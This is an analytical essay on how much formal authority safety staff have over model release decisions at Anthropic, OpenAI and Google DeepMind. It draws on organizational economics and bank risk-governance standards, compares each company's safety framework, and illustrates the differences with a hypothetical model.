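# The formal authority of safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

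## What formal authority means and which companies are compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI systems. Each employs safety staff, whose main work is to assess or reduce the risks of the company's own models. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and design safeguards against misuse. When the company decides whether to continue training a model, use it internally or sell it, the safety staff may make the decision, share in it or only comment on it. Anthropic's founders presented it from the start as a company built around safety, so its safety staff might have more formal authority than those at the other two companies, or they might have similar authority but colleagues who are more willing to listen.

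Many of the relevant rules are in a safety framework, a company's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to develop or release a model. A typical framework names the dangers the company tests for, describes the level of ability at which a model becomes worrying, and sets out the protections the company wants in place above that level. It also assigns these judgements to particular people or committees. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, which it supplemented for legal purposes with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. Each company wrote its own framework and can revise it.

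### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For safety staff, formal authority means a right to make, approve or block decisions under a written rule, contract or corporate charter. Real authority is the influence they actually have, whatever the rules.

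A doctoral jury can have formal authority without real authority. It has the right to reject a thesis, but Aghion and Tirole point out that outside examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it, because it is too late by then to form a view of their own. In such cases, the student and the supervisor have more or less decided the outcome already.

They attribute this to unequal information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects and at first know nothing about their merits. Only the boss has the right to decide. She studies the projects and learns their value with probability *E*, and the subordinate does the same with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. His proposal therefore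 prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, she makes the choice herself in 20% of cases and he effectively makes it in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

She defers like this only if she and the subordinate want reasonably similar things. Aghion and Tirole write *α* for the share of her best possible gain, *B*, that she can expect from his favourite project. A little more study is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her, so she has less reason to check when he is better informed (a higher *e*) or more like-minded (a higher *α*). A boss with too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, also ends up approving what reaches her desk.

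At an AI company, this could help or hurt the safety staff. If only the chief executive can approve a launch but he has no time to read the test results, he may follow the safety team's recommendation every time. The team then has real authority without formal authority. A safety officer who has the right to block a launch but only hears of it the night before is in the same position as the outside examiner.

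The model fits AI companies badly in one respect. Its uninformed boss does nothing until someone proposes a project. In a company racing to release AI models, the product team has already proposed the launch, and it may go ahead if the safety staff cannot finish their tests in time. A sign-off right, a rule that a decision cannot proceed without a given person's or body's approval, reverses that default, which is a reason to care about written rules even where everyone gets on well.

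Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubted that anyone below the top of an organization can hold formal authority. They argued that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so any power lower down is informal and rests on understandings that both sides find worth keeping. If so, a safety officer can stop a launch only while the chief executive has reason to respect that power. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow that a contract, a corporate charter or the law can give a subordinate a right that the boss cannot take back. Baker and colleagues' argument fits well if the chief executive can remove the officer's right by editing a company policy, but it is much weaker if the change needs the consent of a board that the chief executive does not control.

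### Six questions, with a bank's risk officer as the yardstick

Banks have a similar problem, since their traders and lenders earn money by taking risks that other employees are supposed to limit. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body that writes standards for banks, replaced its 2010 guidance on this with *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The current chapter, *Corporate governance*, dates from 1 January 2026. The committee recommends that every large bank have a chief risk officer who runs a risk department independent of the units that bring in revenue. Its recommendations for that post provide a strong answer to each of six questions about a safety officer at an AI company.

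1. Does the safety officer advise, co-sign or veto? An adviser has a right to be heard before the decision and no power to stop it. A co-signer has to agree before anything happens. The holder of a veto can stop a decision without ever having to endorse one. The Basel Committee expects the risk department to challenge risky decisions when necessary, and it wants a bank to delay a new product if the bank cannot yet manage the risks. On loans it is more specific: a risk officer who helps to approve a loan may find it awkward to criticise that loan later, and some banks have found it better to give the officer a veto only.

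2. Who can remove the officer? At a bank, the board of directors or its risk committee should approve both the appointment and the dismissal. The bank should announce a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it.

3. To whom does the officer report? The Basel Committee's answer is the board or its risk committee. The officer should not double as finance chief or chief operating officer, and should not run any part of the business that earns revenue.

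4. Can the officer reach the board directly? A bank's risk officer should have unrestricted access to the board, including the ability to meet it with no executive directors in the room. This adds something to the reporting line, because an officer who reports to the board but only ever sees it in the chief executive's company may choose words carefully.

5. Who controls the staff and budget? The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's budget and pay and review the officer's performance. The bank should also set the pay of risk staff independently of the business line that they watch.

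6. Who can change the rules? The risk department drafts the bank's rules on risk, including how much risk the bank will accept, and the board has to approve them. The risk committee reviews the policies at least once a year. If the bank temporarily goes beyond one of its limits, the risk department should report the exception to the board.

The answers depend on one another. A veto is of little use to an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at once, and job security doesn't help much if the officer has no one to run the tests. Timing also matters, so counting powers is not enough. Aghion and Tirole analyse a case where a subordinate can start a project without permission and the boss can halt it later, though halting it does some harm. The boss then steps in only when letting the project run would do more harm than stopping it. By the same reasoning, an officer will be less ready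 to withdraw a model after release, when customers already depend on it, than to hold it back beforehand.

Bank practice is a demanding standard that only partly fits AI companies. The committee's text is guidance that national authorities adapt, and the committee accepts that a small bank may have to combine posts. Separating risk staff from revenue is also harder at an AI company. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and part of making the product, so the same researcher may do work that a bank would keep separate. A bank is also expected to discuss its risk officer's dismissal with a public supervisor, and an AI company could copy all six answers without having such a supervisor.

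### The three companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had been its vice-president of safety and policy. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, at least nine other OpenAI employees joined the siblings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside its stockholders' financial interests. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its ownership is unusual in that a trust can elect directors and the founders have a special class of share.

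Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" when it announced a funding round on 28 May 2021. It still used that description in June 2026, after a round that valued it at $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Extracts from its incorporation papers, published by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), show that the 2021 version committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, gives the purpose as responsible development "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither statement of purpose contains the word "safety" or gives any employee a right to stop anything.

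*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the theory behind Anthropic's founding, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Under this theory, a company that built AI carefully and published its safety methods could reduce the danger from the whole industry, because competitors would feel pressure to match it. The theory concerns how a company should behave towards its rivals and the public, and it would work equally well whether the careful choices came from a safety officer with a veto or from a cautious chief executive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-sale document, concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and yet "sound as much as possible like a normal company", and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Because the filing is written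 for investors, it is a poor guide to how strongly people inside the company feel, but a better guide to their legal powers.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The business became a public benefit corporation in a restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Sam Altman is the chief executive. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee oversees safety decisions.

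Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014. In April 2023, Google merged it with its Google Brain research team and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. The comparison is complicated by the fact that Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A safety officer there who wanted to bypass management would need to reach Alphabet's board, which also oversees a search engine, a video site and a cloud business.

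### Safety culture and safety offices

The Basel Committee defines risk culture and control functions separately and asks banks for both. It defines risk culture as a bank's norms, attitudes and behaviour when it comes to risk. Control functions are departments, such as risk management and internal audit, that have a duty to give objective assessments independently of management.

A company could easily have a strong safety culture and safety staff with little formal authority. If the chief executive and the safety researchers agree on what is dangerous, the researchers get their way without a veto, and nobody sees much point in giving them one. In a related result, Aghion and Tirole find that the case for leaving formal authority with the boss is stronger when a subordinate trusts that the boss's choices will suit him too. A company whose founders recruited people who shared their worries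 about AI seems to fit that case. So if Anthropic's safety staff turned out to have few formal powers, that would not show that the company takes safety lightly.

Relying on agreement is risky because a new chief executive, a rival's launch or the demands of stockholders may change what the leadership wants. Safety staff without formal powers then have no rule to invoke, and they may also become less forthcoming. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's does better to withhold information that would help her investigate and overrule him, whereas a subordinate with his own right to decide has no such reason.

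A company with a weak safety culture can also give its safety staff strong formal powers. It might create a safety officer with a veto because a regulator or a large customer wanted one, then send the officer test results too late to study, or let colleagues treat every objection as disloyalty. The officer might never use the veto. This could also happen at a very careful company, because nothing unsafe came up for approval, so an outsider who knew only the rule and the absence of vetoes could not tell the two companies apart.

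## Who approves a model under each lab's written rules

The three companies' written rules set out similar steps. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, write up the results and the safeguards, and submit them to whoever decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation. At Google DeepMind, the decision belongs to a review forum, which Google describes without naming its members.

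### Anthropic: two people approve each Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on a document called a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models on public release, and also any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose much greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each danger, such as help with biological weapons, the report covers what the models can do, which safeguards exist, how much risk remains and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Section 3.4 of the policy has five steps:

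1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that follow from it.
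4. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic.
5. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the board and the LTBT must also approve the report.

The staff who criticize the draft in step 2 cannot stop it, but their comments are passed on with it. Directors and trustees should therefore still see any objection that the chief executive and the RSO have overruled, and they can ask about it. Section 4 of the policy also entitles at least 200 employees to read the full text. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance could read it, but most of them now get a lightly redacted copy.

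Marginal risk, in step 5, is the danger that one company's model adds to a world that already contains its rivals' models. Suppose three competitors already sell models that could help an amateur make a weapon. A fourth such model adds less danger than the first did, so its maker could argue for releasing it even if the total danger is high. Any competing company can make this argument, and it gets easier to make as rivals get more careless. This is a good reason to involve people who are not themselves competing. Either the board or the LTBT can block the report by withholding approval, and this is the only point in the policy where anyone outside management must agree before Anthropic proceeds with a model.

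The rule's weakness is that it applies only if the argument about competitors plays "a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic neither defines that phrase nor asks anyone outside management to judge whether it applies. If the report mentions competitors briefly and otherwise relies on safeguards, the chief executive and the RSO can probably approve it by themselves. The board and the LTBT would receive it soon afterwards and could object that they should have been asked to approve it.

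Anthropic has no written rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Step 3 most naturally means that both must approve the report, and Section 4 supports this reading because it lists approving decisions among the RSO's own duties. But a chief executive could argue that the RSO is only "a designated member of staff" and that the chief executive should break a tie, as in most companies, and the policy does not rule this out. The RSO's right to co-sign is therefore a reasonable inference from the text.

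In such a dispute, the RSO could cite Section 4, which makes the officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That arguably includes deciding what a split between the two approvers means. The RSO could also point out that the chief executive cannot rewrite the policy alone, because the board has to approve any change, in consultation with the LTBT. These provisions partly address Baker and colleagues' doubts about formal authority below the top, but the chief executive might still be able to replace the RSO, because the policy contains no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer.

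### Approving a Risk Report is not approving a release

Anthropic says in section 3.1 that Risk Reports will not accompany each new model. For example, it might release a model in January and first cover it in a Risk Report in May. Much of the report that the chief executive and the RSO approve therefore concerns models customers already use. If either refused to approve it, the policy would not require Anthropic to withdraw any of those models. Since withdrawing a model is harder than holding it back, a right to reject the report gives them less power than a right to stop a launch would.

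The RSO's power over a single launch comes from one phrase in section 4 of the policy: "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". This is the closest Anthropic comes to giving a safety officer the right to sign off on a release. The power is real if Anthropic treats every major launch as "relevant", but the policy doesn't define that word or explicitly require a launch to wait for the officer's approval. The phrase also doesn't mention the chief executive, so it doesn't settle whose decision stands if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

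The RSO's other written duties carry less authority. The officer proposes updates to the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, receives reports that staff have broken it, and oversees its implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". Reviewing contracts gives the officer less power than approving them would, and overseeing resources gives less than the board-approved budget that the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's risk officer.

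Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks when it releases one that is significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage by the AI itself or of automated AI research. The five steps in Section 3.4 apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic sets no separate approval procedure for these shorter analyses. If Anthropic decides between two reports to use a powerful model internally, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

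External reviewers also mostly get involved late. Under section 3.6, Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version leaves out important information. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the LTBT the power to request a review of any other report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision. Reviewers cannot block it, though their comments can embarrass the company. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

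The policy contains few fixed conditions that force a halt. Before a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 contains two narrower commitments to delay, in Appendix A. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety. In other situations Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. An RSO who wants to refuse a launch now has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which is harder than pointing to a missing safeguard that the policy required.

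### OpenAI: a committee recommends and the leadership decides

OpenAI has nearly the opposite arrangement, with firmer conditions and safety staff who have less authority. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a second document on 28 May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, and said then that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, but on 1 September it was still applying version 2's thresholds to a new model.

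The framework has two danger levels for each type of risk. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They submit it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a group of its leaders from different parts of the company. Under section 3.3, the SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend deeper research such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

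If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. Section 4.2 then gives the SAG three options:

- recommend the release, if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient;
- request more testing of the safeguards;
- find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, or a more limited release.

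The SAG sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The recommendations do not bind the company. The leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release the model.

Appendix B also removes indirect ways for a committee to gain a veto. If a launch has to wait for a committee's review, the committee can block it by never finishing. OpenAI wrote that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", because the leadership can make decisions without it. The leadership appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who opposed too many launches could expect not to be reappointed. In section 4.2, OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as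 possible".

The SAG decides a few things itself at the start of a review, though the leadership still controls the outcome. When it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the SAG makes "the final determination" (section 3.2), which matters because a model outside the framework needs no reports. The SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to mass harm (section 2.2).

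OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gains no extra authority in an emergency. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the group to fast-track a report, and the chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction". The framework doesn't let the chair suspend a model while the leadership decides.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes a stronger emergency power outside the framework. OpenAI had expanded the automated monitoring of its models during training and testing. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop, whereas a launch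 can go ahead regardless of the SAG's view. The power applies only to a training run or test that sets off an alarm, and safety staff share it with the research team. OpenAI also calls it the "current implementation", so it could change without a new version of the framework.

OpenAI has a similar check for internal use. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Blocking" suggests that a model that fails cannot be used inside the company, but OpenAI did not say in the overview who judges the result or who could waive the requirement.

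The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives some of these conditions legal relevance. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also document why it finds a model's risks acceptable, and the SAG's recommendations inform that justification. This gives the SAG's advice some extra weight, since executives who ignored it might have to explain themselves to a regulator, but it doesn't give the SAG a sign-off right.

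OpenAI also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. Under section 4.3, it may lower its required safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic has no rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than those of a rival it cites. But OpenAI requires no extra approval for a marginal-risk argument, so the chief executive or the delegate can accept one in the usual way.

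Two more provisions limit what the SAG can achieve. Changes to the framework go through the same process as a launch, in which the SAG recommends and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the policy. The SAG also depends on other people for its evidence, because they write the reports it reviews. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

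OpenAI's board sits above its leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and Appendix B lets the board reverse any decision made under the framework, whatever the reasoning behind it, or order a different course. Anthropic's policy gives its board a formal say over a model only in the case of marginal risk, although company law and Anthropic's charter may give the board more authority.

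### Google DeepMind: approval by an unnamed "governance function"

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the clearest rule that a release must wait for approval. Under section 2.1.2, once a model has reached a danger level for misuse, Google releases it externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". It is difficult to find out who makes that decision.

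The procedure begins with a "critical capability assessment," which Google conducts before first releasing a new frontier model externally. Testers look for two levels of danger. At a Critical Capability Level, a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. The lower Tracked Capability Level, introduced in version 3.1, covers harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer analysis and a response plan.

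If a model has reached either level, staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains with them in place. At the critical level, they must also provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The governance function reviews all this before release, and reviews the safety case again if important new information emerges.

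In section 4.1, a single paragraph on governance, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. Google doesn't name a post, committee or person. It doesn't explain whether an objection from the safety review stops a launch or only sends the question to someone more senior.

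Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), its annual account of responsible AI work, is more specific. It describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". The forum is presumably the governance function in the framework, or part of it, but Google doesn't connect the two. The report's description of the forum doesn't cover who sits on it, who chairs it, whether it votes, or what happens to a launch that some members oppose.

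These omissions make it impossible to compare the authority of Google DeepMind's safety staff with that of Anthropic's RSO, because the published text is consistent with both a veto and an advisory role. If the forum decides by consensus and the head of safety is a member, the head of safety could veto any model release, which would be a stronger power than any in Anthropic's policy. If the forum is made up of product executives who only hear from a safety researcher, safety staff have an advisory role like the SAG's.

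Google reviews applications separately from models. A new model for the Gemini app could pass the Launch Review forum and still face an expert risk review of the app. The company also has an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. The council gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of very capable AI. Google describes the council's role as advising on broader matters than whether to launch a given model.

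For misuse risks, such as help with weapons, the framework requires a finding that Google's deployment safeguards are adequate before external release. Google can keep developing the model and let its own employees use it without that finding. For risks from automated AI research and from models that evade human control, the framework also requires the finding before "high-risk internal deployments". Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model at the danger level.

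Google considers marginal risk in its ordinary assessment. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, staff may count that in favour of release, and no additional person or body has to agree. If a model at the critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aim[s] to share" relevant information with governments, but this does not give them a right to stop Google.

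### One invented model in three companies

These differences would matter for a model like Heron, a hypothetical model more capable than anything its developer has released. In automated biology tests, Heron scores slightly above the developer's warning level. Volunteers with a basic science degree do a little better with Heron than without it on exercises related to a known biological threat, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The experts who read the transcripts disagree about whether Heron would help an attacker. The product team wants to launch in three weeks, and the filters meant to block dangerous questions have been tested for only a few days.

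The companies' thresholds for this kind of danger are similar. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level applies to a model that gives such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Google's critical level applies to a model that helps people with low to medium resources cause harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Under OpenAI's and Google's rules, the developer therefore cannot keep Heron below the threshold just by showing that existing chatbots are equally helpful. It can use that fact only later, when it argues about safeguards.

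At Anthropic, the borderline result would not trigger new protections, because the company already plans to keep its existing ones for models with this ability. These include filters, controls on which users may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. The practical question would be whether the filters work for Heron.

The testers could warn that they need more time but could not stop the launch. The RSO could refuse to approve it if the launch counts as a "relevant" decision, and the chief executive could decide to wait. If the chief executive wanted to launch and the RSO did not, the RSO would have a strong claim that the launch lacked a required approval, but no sentence in the policy settles the disagreement.

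Under the RSP, neither the board nor the LTBT would normally have to approve the launch. The LTBT might hear about Heron beforehand, because section 4 entitles it to regular briefings on model training, test results and safeguards, but it has no right to stop a launch based on a briefing. The next Risk Report, which might be months away, would go to both bodies, and the LTBT could request an external review of it. If Anthropic justified the launch mainly by pointing to rivals with equally dangerous models, the board and the LTBT would both have to approve the Risk Report. The sensible reading is that Anthropic must in that case wait for their approval before launching, but the policy doesn't expressly require this.

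**At OpenAI**, the SAG would receive the test scores in a Capabilities Report. It could ask for a laboratory study, but that would probably take longer than three weeks, and the leadership could go ahead without it. Alternatively, the SAG could treat Heron as High to be safe. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has previously treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security.

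Staff would then write a Safeguards Report, and the SAG might well find that a few days of testing was too little and recommend a delay. The chief executive, or a delegate, could accept that recommendation or launch anyway, without needing anyone else's approval. The board could reverse the decision if it learned of it in time. Employees could ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so they might notice that the leadership had overruled the group.

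**At Google DeepMind**, Heron would probably set off an alert. Staff would have to judge whether it had reached the lower, tracked level or the critical level, which is the only one that requires a safety case. At either level, the governance function would have to accept the residual risk before a public launch, and the Launch Review forum could withhold its approval. A separate review could keep Heron out of the Gemini app. Meanwhile, Google's employees could use the model, and a few trusted outsiders might get it under the exception for low-risk releases. An outsider could not tell whether anyone on the safety staff had the power to stop the public launch.

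The three sets of rules would lead to different outcomes for Heron only if the chief executive and the head of safety disagreed. OpenAI's framework gives its chief executive the right to overrule the SAG in that case. Anthropic's safety officer would have a modest advantage, because the chief executive would have to proceed without an approval that the company's policy lists, and explain this to a board and a trust that will see the next Risk Report.

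### What the written rules cannot show

None of this shows whether an RSO has ever refused to approve a model, whether OpenAI's leadership has ever rejected the SAG's advice, or whether the Launch Review forum has ever turned a model down. Companies publish safety documents for the models they release, but usually not for those they don't, and the documents usually don't record whether safety staff rejected a model before approving it.

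A company can publish a lot about a model without showing who decided to delay or release it, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and now believed that the safeguards were sufficient. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. So there is good evidence that the company slowed down while citing its framework. But the announcement describes only what "we" found and believed, and it doesn't mention the SAG. The group may have demanded the delay, or the leadership may have ordered it unprompted. The group might also have opposed the release and been overruled.

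Outside checks on the rules have a similar limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria to assess what each company had committed to. The scores are useful for comparing commitments, but they don't show whose view prevails in a meeting. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and restricts it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO both approved a report. But if the RSO had approved every report, the reviewer would have no reason to ask whether that was because the models were safe or because the RSO felt unable to refuse.

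### Who can advise, co-sign or veto

The table classifies the powers according to each company's written rules. Of the safety staff identified at the three companies, only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has the power to do more than advise on a release.

| Company and rules | Person or body | Written power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Experts and staff critics | Advise | Cannot delay the decision |
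| | RSO | Co-signs Risk Reports; approves "relevant" releases | No rule for a disagreement with the chief executive |
| | Chief executive | Co-signs Risk Reports | Cannot change the policy without the board |
| | Board and LTBT | Each co-signs if marginal risk plays a major role | Otherwise informed, without a right to block |
| | External reviewers | Advise, publicly in most cases | Usually comment after the decision |
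| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | SAG | Advises on releases; decides which models the framework covers | Leadership appoints it and can decide without it |
| | Chief executive or delegate | Decides | Board can reverse the decision |
| | Board | Veto | Depends on learning of the decision in time |
| Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 (April 2026) and Progress Report (February 2026) | Safety reviewers | Unclear | Effect of an objection not stated |
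| | Launch Review forum | Decides on model releases | Members and voting rules not stated |
| | AGI Futures Council | Advises | Concerned with long-term questions |

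## Who is accountable for safety and to whom they report

The written rules mostly refer to posts and committees and don't specify who holds a post, what other work that person does or to whom they report. Anthropic's safety officer is one of its founders and also a senior research executive. OpenAI's head of safety reports to an executive who also runs research. At Google DeepMind, senior executives led or co-chaired the two main safety councils in April 2025. Companies rarely publish their reporting lines, so some of those below are inferred from job titles and are labelled as such.

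### Anthropic: a founder as safety officer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Later versions retained that promise, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The first person to hold the post was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

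Jared Kaplan is probably still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, though the best evidence is six months old. An online profile, *Jared Kaplan*, described him as the officer in June 2026. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, doesn't name the officer.

Anthropic also doesn't say in the policy to whom the RSO reports. As chief science officer, Kaplan presumably reports to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Anthropic promises staff that they can report violations to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives might. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic therefore treats the RSO as very senior, but the policy doesn't give the officer a regular reporting line to the board like the one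 the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's risk officer.

Kaplan is a physicist and an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote a 2020 paper that found that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power grow. At Anthropic he helped develop Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles. This experience equips him to judge the quality of tests of new models.

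As a co-founder, Kaplan also has standing that an ordinary employee would lack. A chief executive who is tired of a safety officer's objections can move the officer to another job, but doing that to a co-founder would be awkward. If Kaplan resigned over a launch, customers and investors would want to know why. He will also have some power that doesn't depend on the post, because the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters once the share sale is complete, according to Anthropic's filing.

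The drawback is that Kaplan judges work he is partly responsible for. If Anthropic's researchers find a way to make Claude much more capable, he has succeeded as chief science officer but may have a problem to deal with as RSO. The Basel Committee's advice for banks would rule out one person holding both roles. As a founder, he presumably also owns a large stake in the company.

Kaplan's closeness to Amodei also makes the second signature on a Risk Report a weaker safeguard. As co-founders of Anthropic, they presumably agree about why it should build powerful AI at all, so each has less reason to check the other's conclusions.

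A founder is a good choice of RSO if the danger is that the chief executive will want to release a model the RSO thinks is dangerous, because a founder is secure enough to refuse. If the danger is that the two will agree and both be mistaken, someone with a different background and no stake in the company would be more likely to object. Anthropic's appointments protect it better against the first danger.

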